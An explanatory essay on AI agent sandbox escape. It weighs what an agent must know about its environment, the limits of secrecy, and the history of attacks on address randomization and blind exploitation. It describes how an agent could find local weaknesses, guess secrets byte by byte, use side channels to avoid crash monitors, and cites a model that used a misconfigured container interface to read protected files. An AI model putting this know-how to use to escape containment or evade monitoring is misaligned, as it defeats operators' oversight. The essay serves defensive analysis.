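# How much knowledge of its environment an AI system needs to break out of it

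## What an escape requires knowing, and what secrecy can protect

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text, to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The model issues a command, reads the result and issues the next one, sometimes for hours without a person intervening. Nobody can be sure in advance which commands a model will issue, so developers usually run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Many developers also keep the details of the sandbox secret. The protection this secrecy provides depends on what an agent would need to know to escape and how easily it could find that out.

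### Sandboxes and escapes

Sandboxes are older than language models. *Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a sandbox, or "jail", as an isolated environment with a limited set of resources. An intruder who takes over a program in the jail gains control of the jail but not of the operating system underneath.

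Agents often run in a container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the operating system kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls every program's access to memory, files and devices. A virtual machine is more isolated because it imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself give access to the host. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), the largest cloud providers typically use small virtual machines or a similar extra layer, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers because they are fast and compatible. A container's host can itself be a virtual machine, as it was in the paper's tests.

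An escape means gaining access from inside a sandbox to something the sandbox was meant to put out of reach. Marchand and colleagues needed a test with a yes-or-no answer, so they counted an escape when the agent read one particular file on the host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, defines escape more broadly, to include subverting the intended boundary. This broader definition is closer to what operators worry about. An agent that reaches the open internet from a sandbox meant to block it has escaped, even if it never touches a file on the host, but using internet access the operator granted is not an escape.

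An ordinary intruder must first get code running on the target machine, and much of conventional security exists to prevent that. An AI agent can run code from the start, because its operator gave it a place to run commands. Any secrecy that helps keep intruders off a machine therefore offers little protection against a program already on it.

### What there is to know, and how an agent learns it

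To escape, an AI system needs a weakness in its environment and enough information to exploit it. The weakness may be an overly permissive setting, a known vulnerability (a publicly disclosed software flaw), or a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about when an attacker first exploits it).

Some of the information is general. It covers how common operating systems keep programs apart, how container software starts up, and which mistakes administrators tend to make. Manuals, source code and security advisories contain all of this, and Marchand and colleagues cite surveys that list more than 200 weaknesses in container software and the layers around it. Local information covers which products run on the machine, their versions and settings, and what the network connects them to. Secret values are hidden random quantities, such as a cryptographic key or the memory address of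 some part of a program. Information about monitoring covers what the operators record, whether anybody reads it and how fast they react. Everything except the general knowledge belongs to the deployment internals, the facts about how a developer runs an AI system: its software, versions, network, credentials, monitoring and operators.

Few escapes require an AI system to have all of this knowledge about its environment. To exploit a permissive setting, it only has to notice the setting. To exploit a flaw in one version of a kernel, it has to know that the environment runs that version. It may also need a memory address if the environment uses address randomization, which places a program's parts at random memory locations so that an attacker cannot predict them. Knowing about the monitoring is never strictly necessary unless the system has to escape unnoticed. Marchand and colleagues could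 drop this requirement from their test by switching monitoring off and not asking for stealth.

Training gives an agent most of the general knowledge it needs to escape, and can also teach it things that look like secrets. Scarfone and colleagues warned that attackers commonly know manufacturers' default account names and passwords, so a default password that nobody changed is not secret.

An AI system can learn most of the local facts by looking around. Marchand and colleagues describe an example from the safety report that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024. During a hacking exercise, the model scanned the network and found a misconfigured control interface for the container software on the evaluation host. Leaving the interface undocumented had not hidden it, and the model used it to start containers and read protected files.

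An attacker who can't learn something by looking may still learn it by trial or through leakage. Trial means acting on a guess and watching for a feedback signal, which is any observable sign of whether the guess was right, such as a crash. Leakage means that the attacker receives something the operators meant to hide. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) gives the example of a server whose error messages contain memory addresses.

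How well these routes work depends on what the system is trying to learn. Software reveals a good deal about itself as it runs, so local facts are hard to hide from a program running alongside it. But neither training nor general exploration will reveal a properly random value. Monitoring may be the best hidden of all, because it can run entirely on the host, where nothing inside the sandbox shows it. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about monitoring if the system finds out only by being stopped.

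### Secret designs and secret values

Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. This requirement covers the tables, code books and apparatus, but Kerckhoffs expressly excluded the key. He reasoned that an army has to give the apparatus to many people, and once too many hold it, any engagement in which one of them takes part may compromise it. The key could stay secret because correspondents could change it at will.

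Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws from this the general rule that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. This rule distinguishes secret values from secret designs. A secret value is a hidden random quantity, such as a password, which an operator can replace in a minute if it leaks. A secret design consists of hidden facts about how a system is built, which are hard to change once known. An operator who relied on hiding which container software was in use would have to rebuild on one of the few alternatives if that became known.

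Being easy to replace makes a secret safer only if someone actually replaces it. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through a long campaign. A password that an operator could change but never does is much like a secret design, because it stays useful to anyone who learns it.

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, stated the principle most briefly as "the enemy knows the system", which is known as Shannon's maxim. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he assumed this partly to make the mathematics tractable. He answered the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system by arguing that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and that it becomes realistic over time because "one must expect his system to be found out eventually".

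Shannon's other answer is more useful for sandboxes. A codebreaker who doesn't know which of three kinds of cipher produced a message can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key and give each kind a probability. A secret design can then be measured the same way as a secret value, in bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability in which n bits means 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. Not knowing which of three equally likely ciphers was used adds about 1.6 bits. Hiding a design adds few bits because people choose designs from short lists and tend to choose the same ones. If a sandbox might be running any of 16 versions of a program, hiding the version adds at most 4 bits, and less if most operators run the same two or three. Cryptographic keys commonly have 128 bits.

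Computer security took this principle from cryptography. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it "open design" and added three reasons for it: many reviewers can examine a mechanism whose design is not secret, a sceptical user can check it before relying on it, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. In NIST's guidance, Scarfone and colleagues wrote that security "should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components". An operator can follow this rule without disclosing anything, provided that the sandbox would hold if every detail became known.

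### The case for hiding things anyway

Saltzer and Schroeder noted a dissenting view in a footnote. They wrote that people accustomed to military security mostly accept that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but that some would still keep the design secret because secrecy may significantly raise "the price of penetration, especially the risk of detection".

Scarfone and colleagues, whose guide contains the open-design rule, also recommended installing server software under non-standard directory and file names and configuring servers not to announce their type and version. They didn't expect either measure to stop a determined attacker, but they expected the attacker to work harder and to request files that didn't exist, which a defender can notice. They wrote that hiding the version deters novices and some malicious software, but that skilled attackers will identify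 the server regardless. Later NIST guidance on surviving intrusions also includes raising an adversary's workload among its aims. According to a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's computer security centre, obscurity works in many cases, but operators should not make it their primary protection.

Of the two benefits, detection looks more durable against an AI agent. Extra work tries a person's patience and has to be paid for in wages, while a program can repeat a failed attempt all night. But hiding a fact helps detection only if the agent has to guess at it. An agent that can read the version number from a local file makes no failed requests. Someone also has to be watching for failed requests. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording break-ins could replace preventing them, because a clever attacker can undo records stored inside the system. This is a reason to keep a sandbox's logs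 outside it.

### The arithmetic of guessing

The work needed to guess a secret value can be calculated exactly. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, a little under 19 bits. That might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer making a million guesses a second can try them all in less than half a second.

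If a secret has N = 2ⁿ equally likely values and stays fixed, an attacker can try the values one by one without repeating any. The right value is equally likely to come at any position in that order, so the attacker needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the chance of success within k tries is k/N. If the system instead redraws the secret after every try, a failed try doesn't rule out any value. Each try then succeeds with probability 1/N, the average rises to N = 2ⁿ tries, and the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ.

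Sixteen bits is a realistic example because 16 random bits protected some memory addresses in a well-known 2004 attack. The times below are for 100 tries a second.

| | 16 bits, fixed | 16 bits, redrawn | 28 bits, fixed | 28 bits, redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tries | 32,768 | 65,536 | 134,217,728 | 268,435,456 |
| Average time | 5.5 minutes | 11 minutes | 15.5 days | 31 days |
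| Success within 32,768 tries | 50% | 39% | 0.012% | 0.012% |

Replacing the secret after every guess only doubles the attacker's work, as would making the secret one bit longer. Making it twelve bits longer multiplies the work by 4,096. Evans and colleagues reach the same conclusion about plain guessing. They find replacement more useful against a leak, if it happens before the attacker uses the old secret, and against attackers who can guess a secret piece by piece.

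So far the attacker has had unlimited tries. Suppose instead that after each failed try the defenders have a chance d of noticing and shutting the attack down. The attacker survives t − 1 failures with probability (1 − d)ᵗ⁻¹. Multiplying this by the chance that try t is the first correct one, and summing over all t, gives an overall chance of success of (1 − (1 − d)ᴺ)/(dN) for a fixed secret and 1/(1 + d(N − 1)) for a redrawn one. When dN is large, both are roughly 1/(dN).

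An attacker guessing a secret can expect to make about 1/d tries before someone notices, where d is the chance of detection per try. The secret protects the system when it has far more possible values than that. With a 16-bit secret and a detection chance of one in 1,000, the attacker succeeds about 1.5% of the time. If the detection chance falls to one in 100,000, the success rate rises to 73% for a fixed secret and 60% for one redrawn after each try. With a 28-bit secret and the same one in 100,000 detection chance, the attacker's chance of success is about one in 2,700.

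"Shut down" has to mean more than ending one run (one agent's attempt at one task from start to finish). If the operator then starts the next run in the same kind of sandbox, a 1.5% chance per run adds up to an even chance after about 45 runs.

Limiting the rate of tries can substitute for detecting them. Scarfone and colleagues suggest refusing logins after a few failures, for example for 30 minutes after three failures. That allows 144 tries a day, so a fixed 16-bit secret lasts 228 days on average instead of five and a half minutes. However, an attacker can lock out legitimate users by failing on purpose.

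These figures apply to an attacker who must guess the whole value with no other information. If the value leaks, the attacker needs only one try, whatever n is. Many attacks don't involve guessing a value at all. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that systematic trial may be logically unable to defeat a good mechanism, so the attacker must wait for a hardware failure or search for an error in the implementation. Escaping a sandbox through a software flaw involves this kind of search. How long it takes depends on the flaw and the attacker's skill, and can't be calculated from n.

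## Address randomization: guessing and leaking a secret memory layout

Many flaws in how programs handle memory are of little use to an attacker who doesn't know where code and data sit in that memory. Since 2001, developers have kept those locations secret by randomizing them. Attackers have tried both guessing the locations and getting them through leaks, and researchers have measured how well each approach works.

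### Why some attacks need an address

A running program keeps its code and data at numbered locations in memory, called addresses. When the program calls a function, it stores the address of the instruction to return to afterwards. If the function then copies an input into a space too small for it, the excess can overwrite that stored address, letting whoever wrote the input choose where the program goes next. This is a buffer overflow, a type of memory corruption.

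To exploit the overflow, the attacker has to know the address of something useful to jump to. For a long time that was easy, because a program laid out its memory the same way on every machine. A UT Austin lecture gives the example of the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 database servers with the same code.

PaX, a set of security changes to the Linux kernel, removed this certainty in July 2001 by adding address randomization, which PaX Team's *20 Years of PaX* (2012) describes as "a stopgap measure". PaX already stopped attackers from running code they had inserted as data, so they had to reuse code already in the program's memory, typically from the C library, which nearly every Linux program loads. Each time a program starts, PaX shifts three regions of its memory by random amounts: the program itself, its libraries, and the stack, where functions keep their working data. On the 32-bit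 processors then in common use, these shifts had 16, 16 and 24 random bits, respectively.

None of this repairs the flaw. The overview document for PaX states that the project targets exploitation techniques and leaves finding and fixing bugs to others. It also explains that randomization helps only against an attacker who needs an address and can't read it. An attack that needs no address works every time, and so does one that can read the address out of the program through a second flaw. Other attackers have to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. The document therefore assumes that something on the system watches for crashes and stops running the program after a small number of them, though PaX itself contained no such mechanism.

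### Guessing sixteen bits

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested how long an attacker would need to guess the secret memory layout. They attacked an Apache web server on Linux with PaX. The current version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on.

A conventional attack of this kind needs both a stack address and a library address. An attacker who must guess both at once has to guess 40 bits. Shacham and colleagues avoided guessing the stack address by using a suitable address that Apache had already left on the stack, so they had to guess only the 16 bits that hid the library. Those bits gave them the location of every function in the library, because PaX shifted it as a single block.

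The way Apache recovers from crashes also helped the attackers. Its main process hands connections to a pool of child processes. When a child crashes, the main process replaces it with a fresh copy of itself that has the same memory layout, so the attackers could work through the possibilities in order. They knew a guess was right when the connection hung for 16 seconds instead of closing at once.

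Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds. It needed 32,768 guesses on average, so the server was handling roughly 150 guesses a second.

Drawing a new layout after every crash would only have doubled the expected number of tries. Randomizing more bits of the address works much better, but 32-bit processors had few more available. Shacham and colleagues estimated that at most 20 bits could practically be randomized, which would have lengthened their attack from under four minutes to about an hour. They expected a 64-bit machine to offer at least 40 bits. At 150 guesses a second, searching 40 bits would take about 115 years on average. They ruled out such a search as a threat because somebody would notice the attack.

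64-bit Linux has randomized fewer address bits than it could. It gave libraries 28 random bits, which would take about ten days to guess at the same rate. In 2022, a change made for unrelated reasons in version 5.18 of the kernel cut this to 19 bits for large libraries, including the C library, which would take about half an hour. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, raised its own setting for the number of random bits in response. The wider address space made guessing impractical only where developers randomized enough of it.

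### The replies from the PaX side

On 29 October 2004, pageexec (2004), one of the people the paper was about, wrote on the security mailing list Dailydave that it contained "some glaring mistakes" but was generally a good overview. Aitel (2004), who had earlier introduced pageexec to the list as the person behind PaX, then asked pageexec, or "Brad", to say what the mistakes were.

The detailed answer survives as a quotation in a message from Eren (2004), so it is easy to credit to the wrong person. Eren added mostly abuse, along with the remark that exploit writers had known the main trick for four years. The quoted text was signed "Brad" and came from an account called spender at grsecurity, a set of Linux security patches developed alongside PaX. The slides from PaX Team identify spender as Brad Spengler, grsecurity's developer. The objections therefore came from someone who had a stake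 in the outcome but also knew the system far better than most of its critics.

Spengler argued that Shacham and colleagues had chosen ideal conditions throughout and drawn from them a conclusion about randomization as a whole. The attacking machine, he noted, was apparently on the same local network as the server, and connecting over the internet would take about a hundred times longer. He said Apache was also accepting 150 connections at once, which other server programs would not do.

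These two points change the 216-second figure more than they change the conclusion. Shacham and colleagues reported that the number of child processes limited their speed, and Apache's default was 150. If 150 processes handled 150 guesses a second, each guess occupied a process for about a second, so an internet delay of a fifth of a second would have slowed the attack by only about 20%. With the same delay and only one connection at a time, the average would have risen to about 11 hours. That would hinder a worm trying to spread quickly, but an attack could still succeed overnight on a server that nobody is watching.

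His complaint about Apache's stack has held up better. Without the usable address that Apache left there, the attackers would have had to find the 24 stack bits as well. At their rate, this would have taken around 15 hours if they could find the stack and library shifts one after the other, but the same 115 years as a 40-bit secret if they had to guess both together. Shacham and colleagues described their attack as generic, and it does apply to other programs that leave a usable address within reach, but their result is much weaker evidence about programs that don't. Guessing is far faster when an attacker can confirm one part of a secret before starting on the next, which the attack of 2014 exploited more fully.

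The most important disagreement concerned crash detection. Shacham and colleagues had considered adding a "watcher" to detect crashes but decided that no reasonable version would work. An administrator can't diagnose an attack in 216 seconds. If the watcher shuts the server down, anyone who can crash the server can take it offline, and they cited an estimate that downtime cost Amazon $180,000 an hour. Blocking the attacker's network address fails if the attacker controls hundreds of thousands of hijacked machines and uses each one only once. If the watcher reacts to ten crashes a minute, an attacker can avoid triggering it by causing nine.

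Spengler replied that an hour of downtime costs less than 100,000 stolen credit card numbers, and he doubted that anyone would use such a large network of hijacked machines against a single server. He wrote that a sensible watcher would react after fewer than five crashes over a long period. He also pointed out that the paper had missed PaX's ability to save a copy of the program's memory at each crash. An administrator could study the copy and find the flaw, so an attacker who guesses thousands of times risks revealing it.

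Cloppert (2006), in *Address Space Randomization*, tested whether a watcher could act fast enough, using a 58-line program that read the system log and blocked the source of any attack PaX reported. In ten tests, the block took effect an average of 0.54 seconds after the first hostile packet. Cloppert estimated that in that time an attacker could try 17 of the 65,536 possibilities over a 1.5-megabit line, or 1,145 on a local network. The tests used one attacking machine, so they don't address the argument about hijacked networks, but they do refute the claim that no watcher could act fast enough.

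Grsecurity instead slowed the guessing down. Moser (2005) relayed a claim by "Brad" that he had already solved the problem, apparently by delaying new processes for about 30 seconds after a crash, though Moser did not know the exact details. At one guess every 30 seconds, finding a fixed 16-bit secret takes 11 days on average. According to LWN, a Linux development news site, programmers proposed similar measures for the standard kernel in 2014 and 2020.

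Spengler was right about crash detection, but it only helps on systems that have it. Shacham and colleagues tested PaX as shipped, without crash detection, and their result holds for servers set up that way. The PaX documentation described a better-defended system, but users had to add the crash detection themselves.

The case for a watcher is even stronger when the attacker is an AI agent in a sandbox. Two of the Stanford objections no longer apply, because the operator knows exactly where the guesses are coming from and can stop the sandbox without taking a public service offline. But agents that write and test software constantly crash programs during legitimate work, so a watcher that reacts to five crashes would stop many harmless runs. It would have to distinguish crashes in the agent's own programs from crashes in the software that confines the agent.

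### Leaks of the kernel's layout

For a program in a container, the kernel's layout matters most, because a flaw in the shared kernel may give access to the host. By 2014 Windows, OS X and Linux all randomized the location of their kernels. The number of possible locations was small. *Breaking Kernel Address Space Layout Randomization with Intel TSX* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2016) lists 64 for the Linux kernel, 256 for OS X and 8,192 for Windows 10, or 6, 8 and 13 bits of randomness.

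Even 6 bits of randomness can be enough to protect against guessing. Hund, Willems and Holz explained in *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR* (2013) that a wrong guess inside the kernel typically crashes the whole machine, so the attacker gets one attempt. With 6 bits, that attempt has a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding, and the crash after a wrong guess is conspicuous. Guessing defeated Apache's 16 bits because wrong guesses there barely set the attacker back.

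Hund and colleagues used a side channel instead of guessing the layout. A side channel is information that escapes through a physical effect of a computation, such as the time it takes. A processor blocks every attempt by an ordinary program to read the kernel's memory, but the time this takes depends slightly on what is at that address. This is because programs and the kernel share the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data and address translations. By measuring these delays, an unprivileged program could reconstruct parts of the kernel's layout. The method worked on four Intel and AMD processors, under both Windows and Linux, and inside a virtual machine. Hund and colleagues also built a defence that had a negligible effect on speed.

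Jang and colleagues thought the earlier attack was barely practical. One version had needed between 17 and 73 seconds and produced a stream of errors that monitoring software would detect. Their method used TSX, a feature of Intel processors that cancels a whole group of memory operations if any part fails. When a forbidden access caused the failure, the processor did not report it to the operating system. The attack found the kernel in under a second on all three systems, with near-perfect accuracy, and revealed which areas held executable code. In *Prefetch Side-Channel Attacks*, also from 2016, Gruss, Maurice and colleagues got around kernel randomization with the processor's instructions for fetching data before a program needs it.

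This changes the 2004 argument, because crash watchers, enforced delays and saved copies of memory all depend on failed attempts being visible. An attacker using Jang and colleagues' method made thousands of failed attempts that a watcher could not see. Adding a few more bits of randomness would only have lengthened a search that took less than a second.

For this attack, Jang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run ordinary programs on the machine, knew its processor and operating system version, and already had a kernel flaw to exploit. An AI agent can run programs by design and can usually find the processor and operating system version by inspecting the machine. Finding a usable kernel flaw is still the hard part, and knowing the layout doesn't help without one.

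Kernel developers responded to these timing attacks in late 2017 with page-table isolation. Until then, the page tables that a processor consults while running an ordinary program also included entries for the kernel's memory. The program couldn't access that memory, but keeping the entries there made switching to the kernel faster. Isolation removes nearly all of them while the program runs. Almost every kernel address then has no entry, whether or not the kernel uses it, so timing no longer distinguishes used addresses from unused ones.

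Isolation removed one source of leaks, but it doesn't cover the branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which instructions will come next. Researchers have also since recovered kernel layouts on newer Intel and AMD processors by timing other instructions. Vendors tend to close these leaks one at a time because each comes from hardware that makes computers faster.

### Fixed locations and secret tags in 2025 and 2026

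Sometimes attackers don't need a leak, because part of the layout was never random. *Defeating KASLR by doing nothing at all* (2025), from Google's security research team Project Zero, describes such a case on Android phones. KASLR is short for kernel address space layout randomization.

The Linux kernel has a second set of addresses that covers all of the machine's physical memory in order. On 64-bit Arm processors, which most phones use, this set always starts at the same address. The kernel's developers fixed the starting point so that memory could be added to a running system, rather than do the extra engineering needed to keep it random too. Pixel phones also load the kernel into the same part of physical memory every time they start. An attacker who knows both facts can calculate a working address for any piece of kernel data, however well the phone randomizes the kernel's ordinary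 addresses. The attacker can't run code through the second set, but can often succeed by changing the kernel's data.

Google Project Zero reported both problems, and the Linux and Pixel teams classed them as intended behaviour. In terms of Kerckhoffs's principle, the Pixel kernel's location had become part of the design rather than a secret value. It was identical on every phone of that kind, so one person had to discover it only once.

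Two later attacks show how the kernel's fixed location in physical memory helps an attacker. In January 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) took control of the kernel on a Pixel 9 without learning its random shift. In May, Google Project Zero (2026) described a flaw in the Pixel 10's video driver that gave ordinary software access to physical memory, including the kernel. Two researchers found the flaw after two hours of reading the code, and a working exploit took less than a day to write. The fixed location saved them from searching for the kernel, though they could probably have found it anyway, since the flaw exposed the memory they would have searched.

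Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes a system in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air that extends the use of secret values from whole regions of memory to individual pieces. When a program asks for memory, the system attaches a secret tag to the piece it provides, and the processor permits only requests that carry the matching tag. A mismatch crashes the app and leaves a record. Neighbouring pieces get different tags, so blocking an overflow from one into the next doesn't depend on chance. The system also changes the tag when it reuses a piece of memory, which stops an attacker from relying on an out-of-date address.

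The tags in Arm's design, which Apple's system extends, are only four bits long, so a blind guess is right about one time in 16. As with the kernel's 6 bits, this is enough protection only if a wrong guess ends the attack and nothing leaks. Apple rejected a faster mode of Arm's design in which the processor reports a mismatch late, because an attacker could act before the report.

Apple also put much of its effort into keeping the tags confidential. Researchers had already recovered tags on Google's Pixel phones through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early in case it needs them. This helps an attacker because a wrong guess made during speculation doesn't crash anything. Apple states that tag values cannot influence speculation on its new processors, and that the system frequently refreshes the random generator that picks them. A leak would also reveal less than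 it did in 2004. Shacham and colleagues could locate the entire C library from one number, whereas a tag protects a single piece of memory.

Apple's internal attack team tested the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild real attacks that had succeeded against earlier iPhones, using new flaws where the old ones no longer worked, but could not restore any of them. The design does not stop overflows that stay inside a single piece of memory, though Apple considers these extremely rare. The result is impressive, but Apple chose both the attackers and the attacks. The protection is also built into phones, so it does not help a Linux server that runs AI agents.

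### What randomization still achieves

With randomization, one set of addresses no longer works on every machine, so an attacker often needs two flaws, one to reveal the layout and one to use it. Jang and colleagues noted that most of the browser attacks shown at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, included a separate leak to reveal the layout. A second flaw takes time to find, and fixing either one breaks the attack.

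Project Zero still considers kernel randomization important against remote attackers, who can't run timing code on the machine. It also had not yet seen anyone use a hardware side channel to defeat randomization on Android outside research. But three years before the Android findings, the same researcher had written that it was time to accept that kernel randomization on PC processors was "no longer an effective mitigation" against local attackers.

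An AI agent is a local attacker against its own sandbox's kernel, so an operator should expect randomization there to do little more than make extra work for the agent. The agent is a remote attacker against a service on another machine, such as the gateway that filters its internet traffic. It can't time that machine's processor from inside, so the secrecy of the layout again depends on how many bits are randomized, whether the service restarts with the same layout after a crash, and whether anyone is counting the crashes.

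## Blind exploitation: the 2014 attack on servers whose program was unknown

In the 2004 attack, the only thing the attacker didn't know was the random shift of the C library. In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone could break into a server without having its source code or its compiled program, the machine instructions the server runs.

### What the attacker lacked and still needed

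An attacker who can't insert new code has to assemble the attack from fragments of code already in the program, and so must know where each fragment is. Normally the attacker finds them by studying a copy of the compiled program. The source code isn't enough, because compiling it on different systems gives different results. Bittau and colleagues compared builds of the same version of nginx, a popular web server, for three releases of Debian Linux. The code began at a different address in each, and the number of usable fragments ranged from 206 to 323. A difference of one byte would break an attack prepared for another build. An operator who compiles nginx from source therefore runs a program that attackers have no copy of, even though anyone can read the source. That program stays the same until the operator rebuilds it.

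The attacker still had to know how to trigger a stack buffer overflow in the server. To find one in a hidden program, Bittau and colleagues suggested sending the server malformed input until something breaks, or guessing that the product contains an open-source library with a known vulnerability. The server also had to restart after every crash, as many do for reliability. The attacker had to be able to tell whether the server had crashed, and a connection that closed without a reply was enough to show this.

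### Guessing one byte at a time

By 2014 many servers protected the stored return address with a second secret value, called a canary. The canary is a random number stored between the input and the return address. The program checks it before returning and stops if it has changed. On a 64-bit machine the canary is eight bytes long, so guessing it all at once would take up to 2⁶⁴ tries.

The attacker decides how far the input overflows. An input that runs over by one byte replaces the first byte of the canary and leaves the other seven intact. The server crashes if the new byte is wrong and keeps running if it matches the old one. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding the right one takes about 128 tries on average. The attacker then keeps that byte and starts on the next.

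For a secret of n bits guessed in pieces of b bits, the average is about (n/b) × 2ᵇ⁻¹ tries, compared with 2ⁿ⁻¹ for the whole secret at once. Eight bytes take about 1,024 tries instead of 2⁶³, which is around nine billion billion. Attackers already used this trick on canaries. Bittau and colleagues extended it to the return address itself, which reveals where the program's code is in memory. They gave these averages for finding an address:

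| System | Random bits | Tries, guessing whole | Tries, byte by byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit Linux | 16 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 512 |
| 64-bit Linux | 28 | 2²⁷ = 134,217,728 | 640 |
| 64-bit Mac OS X | 16 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | 640 |

The last column depends on how many bytes the attacker has to guess, and hardly at all on how random they are. A 32-bit address has four bytes, while a 64-bit address has eight, of which the attacker can predict about three, leaving five. Linux's 28 random bits therefore gave no more protection than Apple's 16. Making the secret one random byte longer would add 128 tries to this attack, but would multiply the work of ordinary guessing by 256.

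Guessing byte by byte also makes detection much less effective. If each failed try has a one in 100,000 chance of being detected, an attacker going byte by byte succeeds more than 99% of the time, while an attacker who has to guess a 28-bit secret whole succeeds about one time in 2,700. Even a one in 1,000 chance of detection per try would stop only about half of the byte-by-byte attacks.

### From crashes to a copy of the program

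Once the attacker knew the canary and an address, they could make the server jump to any location in its code and watch what happened. Most locations caused a crash, but a few made the program pause or return to its normal work, so the connection stayed open. The attacker could use one of these as a marker. If the server reached the marker after running an unknown fragment, the fragment hadn't crashed it, and repeating the test under different conditions showed roughly what the fragment did.

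The attacker needed to find only enough code fragments to call the function that the program used to send data over the network. The attacker could then make the server send its own code from memory and carry out an ordinary attack on a known program.

Crashes revealed very little of the program directly. In the nginx test, the attack found the sending function after 2,179 requests. At one bit per request, that is at most 272 bytes of information, while the builds of nginx that Bittau and colleagues compared had around 400,000 bytes of code. The search could be this short because compilers arrange programs in similar ways, so general knowledge of how compilers work made up for much of the missing knowledge of the particular program. For example, the table through which a program calls outside functions has regularly spaced entries near the start of the code, and one useful fragment turns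 up in most programs.

### Three servers

Bittau and colleagues automated the attack in a tool called Braille and tried it on three servers. The first was nginx, for which they had the source code but treated the compiled program as unknown. The second was an old version of the MySQL database, which used yaSSL, an encryption library with a known flaw. It stood in for a commercial product that contains a vulnerable open-source component. The third was a small private server written by a colleague, who kept both its source and its compiled program secret.

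| | nginx | yaSSL with MySQL | Private server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to read the stack | 846 | 406 | 1,028 |
| Requests to reach the sending function | 2,179 | 1,602 | 1,624 |
| Requests in total | 2,401 | 3,851 | 1,950 |
| Minutes | 1 | 20 | 5 |

The attack on MySQL was slow because the server took a while to restart after each crash. It also needed the most requests, because the overflow left so little room that the tool had to fetch the program in small pieces at first.

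Only the private server was completely unknown, and it is the least realistic of the three. It was a toy program with a stack overflow, which Bittau and colleagues used because attacking real commercial services would have been illegal. The test is good evidence that an attacker can recover a hidden program through a flaw like this, but it does not show how many commercial services have such a flaw.

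Even with a copy of the program, the nginx attack would have needed 846 requests to read the canary and the return address. The other 1,555 requests are roughly the extra number needed because the program was unknown, and at the speed of that attack they took less than 40 seconds. Guessing a fixed random secret of fewer than 12 bits would have taken as many requests.

Hiding the source code protected the server even less. Bittau and colleagues also wrote a version of the attack that used nginx's source, and it needed fewer than 1,000 requests. They ran it on a server with no canary and the main program at a fixed address, so the fair comparison is with the 1,555 requests, not the full 2,401. By that comparison, knowing the source saved roughly 600 requests, or about 15 seconds.

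### How well the attack carries over

Zsolt Imre tried to repeat the work for the security company NCC Group, which published the account as Lewis (2015), *Blind Return Oriented Programming*. The released tool failed against both nginx and MySQL in Imre's test environment. Reading the stack byte by byte worked on both after small modifications. One difference was that in copies compiled on Ubuntu, the return address was not where Imre expected it from the 2014 paper. So the central idea worked, but the automation was too sensitive to the build for a tool meant to attack unknown programs. Imre could also investigate how the vulnerable code worked, which a blind attacker can't do.

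*Evaluating the Generality and Limits of Blind Return-Oriented Programming Attacks* (Keener, 2015), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives tested instructions for reproducing the nginx demonstration, which Keener published after getting help from one of the tool's developers. Keener also examined 16 network services to see whether they met the attack's requirements. About half restarted without drawing new random values. Keener inspected code but did not attack the services, and judged that most were not vulnerable because they either drew new values or lacked the necessary fragments.

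The fragments in the survey also varied with the build. All ten releases of the Redis database that Keener compiled on Fedora Linux had the fragments needed for the more general version of the attack, but only three did on CentOS and none did on Ubuntu. Secrecy therefore has some benefit, because an attacker who doesn't know the build can't tell beforehand whether the attack will work, though one who doesn't mind failing can still try.

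The attack doesn't work on some kinds of overflow, because the attacker has to control the last byte written and many common functions for copying text stop at a zero byte or add one of their own. A load balancer, which spreads connections over several machines, can also defeat the attack by sending successive guesses to servers with different secrets.

### Fresh randomization

The attack depends on the secret staying the same from one guess to the next. If the server draws a new layout and a new canary after every crash, a wrong guess makes the bytes already found useless, so the attacker has to guess the whole secret at once. For 28 random bits, this raises the average number of tries from 640 to about 2²⁸, a factor of about 420,000. For an attacker who was already guessing the whole value at once, the average only doubles.

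Servers often failed to do this because they replaced a crashed process by copying a running one, as Apache did in 2004. Bittau and colleagues recommended starting the program afresh instead and randomizing every part of it. MySQL already started afresh after a crash, but it was still vulnerable because its main program always loaded at the same address and the yaSSL flaw let an attacker skip the canary. The attack would have failed if the main program's address had also been random.

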